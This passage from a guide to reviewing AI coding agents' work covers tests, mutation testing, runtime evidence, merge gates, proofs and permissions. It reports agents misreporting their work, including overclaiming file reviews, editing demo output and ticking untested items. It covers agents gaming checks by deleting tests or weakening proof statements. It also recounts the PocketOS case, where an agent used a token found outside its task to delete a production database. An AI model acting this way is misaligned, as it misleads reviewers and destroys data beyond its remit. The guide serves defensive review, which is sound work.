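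Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) raised the standard, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of these criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code even if nobody states them. If the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, a thorough agent fixes both. This partly answers the complaint about over-strict tests, because a test may reasonably go beyond the written request if a competent contributor could have worked out the requirement from the repository. If the company's other email links already expire and work only once, a reviewer has better grounds for expecting both from the password reset.

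Claude Opus 5.5 led Cognition's results with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra followed with 42.8%. The open-weight model Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero and no solution can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable's solutions must have passed every blocker. The share is higher if some of those solutions lost points on lesser criteria.

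These scores help in choosing an agent, but they don't give the probability that a particular pull request is fit to merge. Cognition deliberately chose hard tasks, and a company's routine work may be much easier. A reviewer can still use the methods, beginning with the one that compares old code and new tests.

### Old tests on new code, and new tests on old code

Changed and removed tests are worth reviewing first, because changing a few characters can disable a check that someone added after an incident. A reviewer can restrict the diff to test files and look for deleted tests, markers that skip a test, and edits to expected values. Looser comparisons are easy to miss. For example, a test that required the exact text "link not valid" may now require only that some text appears.

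The next step is to restore the test files from before the change and run them on the new code. Suppose the service locks an account after five failed logins, and an existing test checks this. If the password-reset pull request changed the limit to fifty in both the code and the test, the restored test would fail and reveal the altered behaviour. Sometimes the old test should fail because the requirement has changed. The developer should then be able to name the decision that changed it, rather than just saying that the test was failing.

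The opposite comparison runs the new tests on the old code. Lu and colleagues use it because a test that passes while a bug is still present can't be testing for that bug. A reviewer checks out the version before the change, copies in the new tests and runs them. Any test that passes needs an explanation, but there may be a good one, such as that it protects existing behaviour the change could have damaged.

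The reason a test fails also needs checking. If the old code has no function with the name the test uses, the test will fail without checking any behaviour. Pandey describes a workflow at Salesforce that confirms each test fails for the expected reason before the agent writes the code.

This check works well for bug fixes and poorly for new features. The company's service had no password reset before the pull request, so all 40 tests fail on the old code. They would fail even if they checked nothing useful about links.

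### Breaking the code on purpose

Mutation testing asks whether tests would fail if the code were wrong. A person or a program introduces a small fault, such as reversing a comparison or deleting a line, and runs the tests. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected the fault. The tester then restores the code and tries another fault. The result is a score:

mutation score = faults detected / (faults introduced − faults that change nothing)

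The subtraction is necessary because some edits don't change the program's behaviour, so no test could detect them. Deciding which edits those are takes judgement, which Yu and colleagues left to a vote of three models.

For the password reset, a reviewer could start with six faults, and the invented results might look like this.

| Deliberate fault | Result of the 40 tests |
|---|---|
| The link checker accepts every link | All pass |
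| The link checker ignores whether the account is active | All pass |
| `LINK_LIFETIME` is 15 hours, not 15 minutes | All pass |
| The code stores the time of the request as `expires_at`, without adding the lifetime | 1 fails |
| The email goes to another customer's address | 3 fail |
| The service does not save the new password | 4 fail |

The first row matters most because, with that fault in place, anyone could take over any account with a made-up link and the tests would still pass. The edit takes about a minute and shows that none of the 40 tests depends on the real link checker. The third row exposes the test that repeats the implementation. The fourth shows that a test checks the accuracy of a value the program never uses.

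The score here is three out of six, but the location of the undetected faults matters more than the overall figure. A mutation-testing tool might introduce 200 faults, of which the tests detect 170, a respectable 85%. If 12 of the 30 undetected faults are in the link checker, and the tests detected none there, the most sensitive function in the change has no protection. Reviewers with little time can therefore introduce faults only in the code that controls access, money or deletion.

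A high score can also mislead because mutation testing only alters existing code. Suppose the developer removes the stand-in and adds three tests: a valid link works, a link with an altered code does not, and a link to an inactive account does not. Those tests could detect every fault introduced into the link checker, earning a perfect score on that function, even though a link from last spring would still open the account. The code has no expiry check to alter, so mutation testing can't reveal that one is missing. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a correct human fix, which they could alter by leaving out a check, but someone reviewing a new feature usually has no correct version.

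### Adding cases from the requirement

The missing test case can only come from the requirement. It is already on the list that the reviewer wrote before opening the diff, as a link opened 16 minutes after the request. The test sets a fake clock to 10:00, requests a reset, and reads the link from the email that the service would have sent. It then moves the clock to 10:16, opens the link and expects a refusal. The clock and the email service are stand-ins, but the test uses the real link checker, which decides whether to accept the link. The submitted version fails this test.

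A second test should check that a link still works at 14 minutes. Without it, code that refuses every link could pass the 16-minute test. "Expire after 15 minutes" is ambiguous about what should happen at exactly 15 minutes, so a test that allows only one result there would be too strict unless somebody has decided which result is correct.

An agent can write these tests too, if it works from the request and not from the code. It is probably best to use a fresh session with access to the ticket and the instructions for running the service, but not to the first agent's implementation or tests. The second agent could still misread the ticket in the same way, particularly if it runs on the same model. A person should therefore read the test names and expected results, which might come to ten lines for the password reset.

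Pandey recommends a table that maps each success criterion to the code that implements it and the test that demonstrates it. The table for the password reset would have a row for "a link stops working after 15 minutes", and whoever filled it in would find no code or test to enter. An agent might fill the row anyway, with the line that sets `expires_at` and the test that checks its value. So the reviewer has to open the listed test and check whether it would fail if old links still worked.

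Pandey's team used the table as part of a longer process on a feature that ended with more than 4,500 passing tests and needed one decision from a person. This is the company's own account of a single feature, with no comparison against work done without the table. The most persuasive detail is the decision itself, which was whether removing a link to a data field should also clear the fixed text around it. The answer contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the team had to correct the success criteria and the tests before the agent went on. If the agent had settled the question alone, its tests would have passed whichever answer it chose.

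### Descriptions of work that is not there

Reviewers usually read a pull request's description before the tests or the code, and agents write most of these descriptions. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with changes in 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch in 406 (1.7%).

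They could not read them all, so they used a formula:

score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The first is high if the length of the description fits the size of the change, the second if the kinds of file the description mentions (such as tests) are among those the agent changed, and the third if its wording fits the type of task. A total below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

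In a sample of 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the formula found 55% of the real mismatches, and 74% of the pull requests it flagged were real mismatches. Adjusting for those rates would raise the 406 to about 550, or 2.4% of the total, but this is only a rough correction because the sample was not random.

The larger limitation is that the formula misses most false statements about what code does, so the 1.7% leaves them out. The password reset's description is long, mentions tests and a README that the agent did change, and reads like the description of a new feature. With invented values of 0.9, 1 and 1 for the three parts of the formula, it would score 0.97, but the formula does not test whether the links expire.

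Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent pull requests by type. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed work that was not in the change. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder text or were incomplete. Omissions may be more dangerous than false claims, because a reviewer who looks for a promised feature will notice that it is missing but has no reason to look for a change that the description doesn't mention.

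Many of the flagged pull requests probably didn't mislead reviewers. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406, and people merged only eight of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that the agent opened some as drafts before doing the work. Across all five agents, people accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Even so, people merged 115 pull requests with seriously inconsistent descriptions.

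Reviewers also can't judge a description's accuracy by how well organised it is. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) measured the style of 33,596 pull request descriptions from the same five agents, including their use of headings, lists, emojis and polite phrases. Only OpenAI's Codex used headings and lists often. It also had the highest merge rate, at 82.6%, and the shortest median time from opening to closing, at 0.02 hours. Across the agents, more structured descriptions were associated with quicker responses.

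A time of 0.02 hours is little more than a minute, which is too short for anyone to read a description and check it against the code, so it doesn't show that clear headings help people review faster. Many of these pull requests probably came from people who merged their own agent's work as soon as it appeared. Cursor's pull requests had the second-highest merge rate, at 65.2%, even though their descriptions were mostly plain text. Watanabe and colleagues make no causal claim and suggest that structured descriptions may simply accompany easier changes or better code.

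### A README that was ahead of its code

Documentation can mislead people long after a merge, and they may have no reason to open the code. In a public example from January 2026, Cloudflare, a company that runs a large internet network, published a blog post by one of its engineers about a Matrix homeserver that runs on Workers, its service for hosting code. Matrix is an open system for encrypted messaging, and homeservers are the servers that organisations run to exchange messages over it. The README in the accompanying repository described the software as "production-grade".

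The code did not support that description. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Matrix Homeserver Demo Sparks Debate over AI-Generated Code Claims* (2026), a comment in the authentication code read "TODO: Check authorization", marking work still to be done. The server also lacked Matrix's method for settling conflicts between servers. Matthew Hodgson, who co-founded Matrix, compared it to "a filesystem which ignores permissions". He added that the code was a useful demonstration and could become the basis of a working server.

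About six hours after publication, Cloudflare labelled the post a proof of concept and a personal project. The README also changed, and a copy on GitHub now describes the software as an example prototype, does not endorse it for production, and says that Claude Code helped with the implementation. *Cloudflare Matrix Homeserver* (2026) reproduces a comment by Jade Ellis, who develops another Matrix server and believed that AI had also written the post and the README. Whether or not AI wrote the first README, nobody had compared it with the code before publication.

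The correction to *Building a serverless, post-quantum Matrix homeserver* was incomplete. In the edited version, Kuntz still writes that the project ported event authorization and the resolution of conflicts between servers, the two features that critics had found missing. The post also names Synapse as the program the project started from, but then describes lessons from porting a different one, Tuwunel. The server is supposed to be written in TypeScript, but several code samples are in Rust. A reader could notice these contradictions without opening the repository, and they are a good reason to distrust the claims that are harder to check.

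Searching the repository for "TODO" would have taken seconds and found the missing authorization check. The same search would find nothing in the password reset, because the agent left no note there about the expiry. Somebody who knew Matrix could also have logged in as an ordinary member of a chat room and tried an action reserved for its administrators. InfoQ quotes Hodgson's sympathetic remark that someone using a language model to prototype an unfamiliar protocol may not know where to check whether the agent is overstating. A team new to a protocol therefore needs a reviewer who knows it.

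### Turning each claim into a check

For each claim in the description and the README, the reviewer of the password reset can write down an observation that would prove it false. The first three claims below come from the invented pull request described earlier, and the others are typical additions.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reset links expire after 15 minutes | Move the clock forward 16 minutes and open a link | False: the link works |
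| All tests pass | Run the tests on the exact version under review | True |
| The pull request adds password reset | Request a link, choose a new password and log in with it | True |
| The tests cover link checking | Make the link checker accept everything and rerun the tests | False: all 40 still pass |
| The change does not affect login | List the changed files and run the old login tests | True, if the old tests pass and nothing else in the list touches login |
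| The feature is secure and ready for production | None | Too vague to be true or false |

The last claim most resembles "production-grade". No single observation could refute it, so the reviewer should ask the developer to delete it or replace it with specific statements, such as "a link works only once" or "the service sends at most five reset emails an hour". Each statement can then have its own row.

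To find changes that the description omits, the reviewer works in the other direction, from the diff to the description. The reviewer lists the changed files and crosses off those that the description accounts for. A changed email template is an obvious part of a password reset, but the developer should explain a new software dependency or an edit to the CI settings before anyone approves the change.

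When a document and the code disagree, the reviewer has to find out which one is wrong. Here the developer asked for links that expire after 15 minutes, so the code has to change. If the agent had added the sentence about the time limit to the README unprompted, deleting it would make the README accurate. But customers' reset links would still never expire, and someone at the company would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

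## Getting evidence that the code was run

Most of those checks require someone to run the software, and a busy reviewer may be tempted to accept the agent's word that it has already done so. Agents often finish with a message such as "I tested the reset flow and it works", but an agent can make that claim without having run anything. Runtime evidence is a record of what happened when someone or something ran a stated version of the code.

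*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) distinguishes soft from hard evidence by what a checker has to trust. An agent's account of its own work, including its written reasoning, is soft evidence, because anyone who relies on it has to trust the agent. A fresh test run or a comparison of two database snapshots is hard evidence, because a checker can confirm it without knowing what went on inside the agent. Under the proposed contract, a task counts as finished only when hard evidence supports it.

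### How often the claim and the record differ

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions. Agents running on twelve models reviewed sets of files, such as a billing service's code, that were small enough for each model to take in at once. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

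In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. These claims were about reading files, so the figures may not apply to claims about running code. Newer versions of several of the models have also since come out.

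Developers encounter false reports in ordinary work too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in these sessions in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its actions. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Such episodes became less frequent overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. The count excludes false reports that developers didn't notice.

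### What a usable record contains

A reviewer who did not watch a run can rely on a record of it only if the record meets five conditions.

| The record should | What could go wrong with the password reset otherwise |
|---|---|
| Name the exact version of the code | The tests passed on an earlier draft |
| Postdate the last edit | The agent tidied the link checker after testing it |
| State what ran and who ran it | "Tested" meant that one page loaded |
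| Come from a system the agent cannot alter | The agent typed in the output it expected |
| Allow someone else to repeat the run | Nobody can tell a real result from a lucky or invented one |

A commit identifier usually also shows whether the code was edited after the run, because any later edit changes the identifier. But agents often run code before committing it, and the log of such a run may not identify the version. The order of events is then the best evidence available, and the run counts as evidence only if no edit follows it.

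The timing of a run matters because later edits can break working code. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) made a small language model revise short Python programs three times, whether or not the programs needed revision. When the model had up-to-date test output, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two.

Old test output can lead to new faults. Gao and colleagues gave a somewhat larger model correct programs and failure reports from earlier, faulty versions. The model broke the program in 34 of 135 attempts, compared with 4 of 135 when the reports described the current version. Both models are weak by current standards, so the rates may be much lower today. A reviewer who reads an old log can still mistake its failures for current ones.

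*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen et al., 2026) describes how a company that sells an AI design tool enforces the version condition. On one pull request, the company's software had confirmed by 14:16 that the approved version was running properly in a test environment. At 14:59 a review led to a new commit, which voided both the approval and the test evidence. When an agent inspected the replacement an hour later, the CI results were still for an earlier state of the merge, so it stopped instead of accepting them. Pang and colleagues work for the company and report only this case, so we don't know how often the rule works.

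They also warn that different records support different claims. A deployment service that replies "OK" has accepted a request, but the new version may not be running yet. A reset page that loads without an error shows that the server is up, but it doesn't show that old links stop working.

Even a tool built to record what an agent ran may not stop the agent from changing the record. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built* (Willison, 2026) presents a tool that runs the commands an agent gives it and puts the real output into a document for the developer to read. However, the document is an ordinary text file, and Willison has seen agents edit it directly, which can leave it showing output that no command produced.

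Showboat can also rerun every command in a document and compare the new output with the old. If CI does this on a machine the agent can't reach, an invented result should show up as a difference. Output that legitimately changes between runs, such as the random code in a reset link, will show up too, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

### How often agents check their last edit

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often agents run any check after their final edit. They studied 45 working sessions from April to October 2026, in which the first author used only the Copilot agent in VS Code for work at Intel. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and 893 episodes included code edits.

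A rule-based classifier then searched each episode for a check after the last edit, such as running tests, a build, automatic code analysis or the changed script, or opening a page in a browser. It found none in 224 of the 893 episodes (25.1%).

To see how often the classifier was right, the first author inspected 30 episodes with each label. The "unverified" label was right in 25 of 30 cases (83.3%) and the "verified" label in 29 of 30 (96.7%). The corrected estimate adds the unverified episodes that the classifier labelled correctly to those it had wrongly labelled as verified:

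0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

An estimated 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without independent verification (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The interval reflects only the uncertainty from inspecting a small number of episodes. Differences between developers, products or kinds of work could be a larger source of uncertainty.

The agents also kept to-do lists. They marked 322 items complete after making edits for them, but for 186 (57.8%) they ran no check between the edit and the tick. This share is much higher than the one for episodes, possibly because an agent can tick off several items and then test them all together. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a ticked item as tested, though a check may appear later in the log.

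Other limitations push the estimates in opposite directions. The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so it counts a failed test as verification. It also can't detect the developer trying out the program outside the agent's session, so the developer may have checked some of the "unverified" work. Khan and Kumar K S cite *AgentLens* (2026) as support from another setting. It found that 10.7% of passing benchmark runs had a poor process, but that figure combines missing verification with faults such as blind retries, so it doesn't confirm the 23.4%.

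Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the agents' 3,697 checks, while running the changed program made up 40.3% and checking a page in a browser 20.5%. An early version of the classifier missed many of these informal checks and put the unverified share at 42.1%. Someone searching a session log only for test commands would make the same error.

The password reset would count as verified in this study because the agent ran its 40 tests after the last edit. The study measures whether a check took place, a much lower standard than whether the check could have found the fault.

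### Evidence that expires when the code changes

A strict version rule is expensive in a busy repository. If every commit voids every earlier result, then correcting a spelling mistake on the billing page means retesting the password reset. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a tool that voids a result only when the code it depends on has changed. It works in four steps:

1. Assay treats each folder of code as a module and computes a digest of its files.
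2. It reads the import statements, which list the other code a file uses, and gives each module a combined digest that also covers every module it depends on, directly or indirectly.
3. When someone claims that a module's tests pass, Assay records the command that ran, whether it succeeded, a digest of its output and, where it can, the number of tests. It signs this record and ties it to the module's combined digest.
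4. Before a merge, Assay computes the combined digest again. If it has changed, the claim is stale and someone has to repeat the check.

Suppose the password-reset module uses the accounts and email modules, and H is the function that computes a digest. Then:

combined(reset) = H(files in reset, combined(accounts), combined(email))

Editing the accounts module changes its combined digest and therefore the combined digest for password reset, so the earlier test result no longer counts. The result still stands after an edit to a billing module that none of the three uses, because nothing in the formula changes.

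Tiwari and colleagues simulated random edits to five public repositories. When four modules changed, Assay required new checks for 7.9% to 81.9% of claims, depending on how closely the modules were connected. If every claim had been tied to the whole repository, all of them would have needed new checks. Tying each claim only to its own module would have required fewer checks but missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed rechecking.

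They also wrote twelve scripted cases to test the merge gate, the program that allows or blocks a merge. It admitted the three honest cases and blocked the other nine, including these:

| What the script did | Why the gate blocked it |
|---|---|
| Ran the tests before making the edit | The combined digest had changed |
| Tested the edited module but not those that depend on it | Evidence was missing for the other modules |
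| Broke the code and recorded a real test run | The tests failed |
| Broke the code and recorded a false test command | The command was not a plausible test run |
| Broke the code and deleted the test that would fail | Fewer tests ran than before |
| Approved its own claim | Approval has to come from someone else |
| Forged entries in the record | The signatures did not match |

In the deleted-test case, the remaining tests did pass, and a careless reviewer had accepted the result. The gate detected only a drop in the number of tests, which it allows if a person signs off. An agent could keep the number the same by replacing each deleted test with an empty one. Tiwari and colleagues suggest tracking each test by name, but an empty test could keep the old name.

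They designed both the attacks and the defences, and no AI model took part, so the nine-out-of-nine result is weak evidence of how the gate would perform against an agent trying to get round it. Assay can also miss dependencies that a program sets up while running, because they don't appear in import statements. Its signatures, like any signatures, can be trusted only if the agent can't get the key.

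Assay would let the faulty password reset through if a colleague accepted the test result. The 40 tests ran on the current code with a real test command, all passed, and none had disappeared. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the gate checks whether evidence is plausible, not whether it is sufficient.

### Getting answers out of a session record

Many teams already have a record of what their agents ran in their session logs. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a reviewer's questions can be answered from such a log. It starts with seven information needs that an earlier study identified in 900 review discussions and adds four that matter more when an agent wrote the code. The table phrases most of them as questions.

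| Reviewer's question | What the log can offer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent, model and request produced this? | The session's details and the prompt | Full |
| What shows that it works? | Checks after the last edit, their results and who wrote them | Partial |
| Does the description match the change? | The agent's closing claims, next to what it did | Partial |
| Why did the agent do it this way? | The reasoning it gave before each edit | Partial |
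| How does the change fit the surrounding code? | Files it read but did not change | Partial |
| Was the change necessary? | Whether it saw a failure before its first edit | Partial |
| Was there a better solution? | Edits it tried and then reversed | Partial |
| What else could the change affect? | Whether it looked for other uses of the edited code | Partial |
| Should this be several pull requests? | Groups of edits that served separate goals | Partial |
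| Does the review need a specialist? | Nothing | None |

Even a full answer means only that the log contains the information. When the answer is partial, the reviewer has to interpret the evidence. For example, a passing test in the log doesn't show whether the test ran the changed code.

Estes and colleagues propose a program that extracts these answers so that reviewers don't have to read the whole log. The program numbers every step and labels each one by type, such as search, edit or test run. Fixed rules then select the steps that bear on each question, and a checker confirms that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text. The summary labels the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation, to keep reviewers from mistaking it for a record of what happened.

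For the password reset, an extracted entry might read: "After the last edit, the agent ran 40 tests (step 212). All passed. The agent wrote all 40 in this session." A reviewer who sees that no older tests were run has a reason to try the feature. The entry would not mention expired links, because the log contains nothing about them.

Estes and colleagues have not yet tested such summaries on reviewers. They plan to compare the summaries with the raw log and with the diff alone, and to measure how often people approve incorrect changes. Extracts, like full logs, need scanning for secrets. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions.

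### Whether a full log helps the person or program checking it

The best evidence so far comes from a study of AI reviewers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave six language models different kinds of information about coding agents' patches, including the full log, and asked them to accept or reject each patch. The projects' official tests determined the right answer. The full log did not give the best balance between catching faulty patches and accepting good ones for any of the six models. With the full log, one model caught only 17% of the patches with missing behaviour.

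When the reviewers received a structured summary with unchecked warnings about what might be missing, they caught more faults but also rejected more good patches. On one set of patches, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty ones but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones, so its rejections barely helped a developer tell the two apart.

Adding the results of the official tests improved both rates for five of the six models, and two of them judged all 122 patches correctly. But the same tests had defined which patches were correct, so the models had in effect been given the answer. The experiment shows that even a fairly weak reviewer can use a decisive result, but not where to get one when no such tests exist, as is usual with a new feature.

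Guo and colleagues then tried to produce results without the official tests. A model wrote a test for each problem, and the researchers kept it only if it failed on the old code. Of the 121 patches in this part of the study, 74% were faulty and 26% acceptable. Among patches that failed the model's test, 82% were faulty, and among those that passed, only 30% were acceptable. Neither result changed the odds much, and a pass was especially weak evidence.

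A log can also mislead because it contains the agent's arguments for its own work. Estes and colleagues cite earlier research in which verifiers that read session logs chose better patches but could be swayed by the agent's reasoning. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) proposes reducing this influence by splitting the log into two views. One contains the agent's exploration and reasoning but not the patch, and the verifier uses it to work out how the agent meant to solve the problem. The other contains the patch and its context but not the original request, and the verifier uses it to infer what problem the patch solves. The verifier then compares both accounts with the request.

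A careful verifier that saw only the password-reset code might infer that the request was to "email a reset link and store its expiry time". The developer had asked for links that expire, and the difference would point towards the fault. A less careful verifier, like a human reader, might be misled by the name `expires_at`.

### Running the change again

A reviewer who doubts a record can have the code run again to produce a new one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a review system in which an agent runs each proposed change in a separate environment and collects logs, a trace of the code that ran and screenshots. Another agent summarises the findings, and every statement links to the report it came from. The design has no measured results, but some of it is already in use. At the company Pang and colleagues describe, software confirms which version is running in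 the test environment, checks for restarts and error messages, and tries the service as a user would.

By contrast, the merge gate that Kainan and Hershman propose checks the signed records but does not rerun anything, so an accurate log of an inadequate test would still pass.

For the password reset, a rerun takes three steps and some waiting:

1. The reviewer downloads the exact commit under review to a clean machine that the agent has never used, and notes the commit's identifier.
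2. The reviewer starts the service with a test database and a program that catches outgoing email instead of delivering it.
3. At 10:00 the reviewer requests a reset for a test customer. At 10:16 the reviewer opens the link from the caught email.

The service should refuse the link, but it shows the new-password form, and the new password works at the next login. Unlike the 40 tests, the running copy uses the real link checker. Waiting sixteen minutes also means the check uses the real clock, though a team that wants CI to repeat the check on every change will probably prefer to move the clock forward.

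The reviewer's note should give the commit identifier, the two times, the expected result, the actual result and the commands for starting the service, so that the developer can reproduce the failure. Once the agent has added the missing check, the reviewer has to repeat the run, because the old note describes a commit that is no longer the one to be merged.

An agent could carry out the same steps and save the reviewer the wait. The result would be just as useful if a system outside the agent's control recorded it and the sixteen-minute case came from the developer's request rather than the agent's own idea of what to test.

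### What a successful run leaves open

Suppose the corrected version refuses the link at 10:16. The run shows what happened with one link, on one machine, on one occasion.

Running code shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried, and it may fail on another that looks trivial. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an agent had to make Django, the website framework, reject values other than true and false for a certain setting. Its patch checked whether the value was in the list (True, False) and came with a test. Someone who tried the word "yes" would have seen the patch correctly reject it. But the patch still accepted the number 1, which Python treats as equal to True, so it failed the official test.

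Production may also differ from the machine used for the run. Suppose the corrected code stores the expiry time in the server's local time but compares it with universal time. On a reviewer's machine in London in January, the two are the same and the link expires on schedule. On a server in New York, the stored time is five hours behind, so every link looks expired as soon as it arrives. Running the code in an environment with production settings would reveal this, which is one reason to do so before customers get the change.

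A rare fault can go unseen through many repeated requests. If a fault appears in one request out of 1,000, independently each time, the chance that it appears in none of 100 requests is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. It takes about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Faults that depend on timing, such as one triggered when two people open the same link at the same moment, are often rare. A reviewer learns more about them by deliberately arranging that timing than by repeating the ordinary case.

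### When a proof gives more

A machine-checked proof can cover every input at once. Somebody writes the required property as a precise statement, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a program such as Lean checks each step. For the link checker, the statement could be:

for every link L and every time t later than created(L) + 15 minutes, the checker rejects L at time t

Proving this about the actual code would show that every late link fails, including those no reviewer thought to try. Writing the statement also settles whether a link may work at exactly 15 minutes, which the request didn't specify, because "later than" allows it.

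The proof covers only the statement itself. As with the tests, the team needs a second statement, that valid links work before the deadline, to rule out a checker that rejects everything. Neither statement covers whether the email goes to the right customer. Both depend on the clock being right and on the database returning the creation time it stored. A wrong clock could let an old link through without contradicting the proof.

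People therefore still have to review the statement, and an agent that can change it can make its task easier, much as it can by weakening a test. *ProofPatch* (2026), a tool for reviewing Lean files, addresses this by locking statements. It also lists the axioms (assumptions accepted without proof) that an agent may use. The agent works on a separate copy of the files, and a gate checks the result and reports any violations it finds.

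*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) describes similar checks in a project that used several agents to formalise statistical theory. The project accepted a finished proof only if it had no gaps. In Lean, an author can mark a gap with the word `sorry`, and the rest of the file will still compile with a warning. The project also compared the axioms with an approved list, checked every change to the main theorem and rebuilt the combined work from scratch at each checkpoint.

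Few web services have precise statements of what their code should do, and writing them for all 900 lines of the password reset would probably take more work than it saved. The link checker is a better candidate because it is short and controls access to accounts. An agent could not honestly prove the statement about the submitted version, because the statement is false for that code. The agent would have to add the missing expiry check, change the statement, assume a new axiom or leave a gap in the proof. If the statement is locked and the proof is checked for new axioms and gaps, only adding the expiry check would pass.

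## Limiting what the agent and its code are permitted to do

Even a proof that the link checker rejects every late link would not show what else the agent could reach while writing the checker. A diff lists the lines an author changed, but not the files, accounts and servers the author could access. The 900 lines of the password reset would look the same whether the agent worked in a sealed copy of the repository or on a laptop with a key to the live database in the next folder. A company decides which employees to trust with such a key, but an agent that runs under an employee's account gets it too, usually without anyone deciding that it should.

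### Three sets of permissions

A scoped permission covers only named resources and actions, usually for a limited time. A reviewer has to look in three places to see how well a team has scoped its permissions.

| Who holds the permissions | Where to find them | What the password reset needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, while working | The account it runs under, the files and stored passwords it can read, the servers and tools it can reach | One copy of the repository, a test database with invented customers, permission to push to one branch |
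| The build system, while testing | The CI settings files, the secrets stored with the CI service, the token each job receives | Read access to the code |
| The finished program, in use | Its database login, its production secrets, the outside services it can call | Reading and updating accounts, storing reset links, sending email |

Such lists are easy to get wrong, so it helps to test them from the agent's workspace by trying actions that should fail, such as connecting to the production database or opening a file in the developer's home folder. If either attempt works, the agent has that access too, even if the settings appear to block it.

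The agent should have its own account, because an agent that uses the developer's login can do everything the developer can, and the company can't shut it out without locking out the developer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar arrangement in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The user's passwords stay outside the agent's environment, and each session gets its own token, which has fewer rights and can be revoked separately. If the token expires with the session, another agent that finds it in a file months later can't use it.

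The main restriction on the build system is to keep deployment keys away from any job that runs unmerged code. The finished program can have its own database login that reads and updates accounts but has no access to the payments table. Then a fault in the password reset can't expose payment records, even if every reviewer misses it.

### How an agent deleted the PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the service for trying out changes.

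The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume (a disk that holds data) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It needed an API token, a string that authorises requests to Railway's systems, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed the agent to delete the volume that held the live data, which took one request and nine seconds.

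Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

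Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which to choose. Railway's *Public API* documentation, as of December 2026, suggests that both are partly right. A customer can limit a token from the dashboard to one workspace or one environment, such as staging, but the page describes no dashboard token that can only change domains.

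This matters for deciding which limit would have helped.

| Limit | Likely effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| An instruction not to run destructive commands | None: the agent had one and ignored it |
| A token limited to the production environment | Perhaps none, since the live volume was in that environment |
| A token limited to staging | No deletion of live data, but no way to manage the live domains |
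| A token limited to domain changes | No deletion |
| No production token where the agent could read it | No deletion |
| A 48-hour delay before deletions become final | A short outage, then an undo |
| Backups stored separately | Loss of the data added since the last backup |

The only limit PocketOS could have applied itself that would have stopped the deletion was keeping the token out of the agent's reach. But that requires someone to remember every file containing a token. The delay would have prevented nearly all the loss without relying on anyone's memory, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Railway's dashboard already had such a delay, and *Changelog #0288* (2026) reports that the company extended it to requests like the agent's. In a support thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway staff said they were also separating backups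 from volumes.

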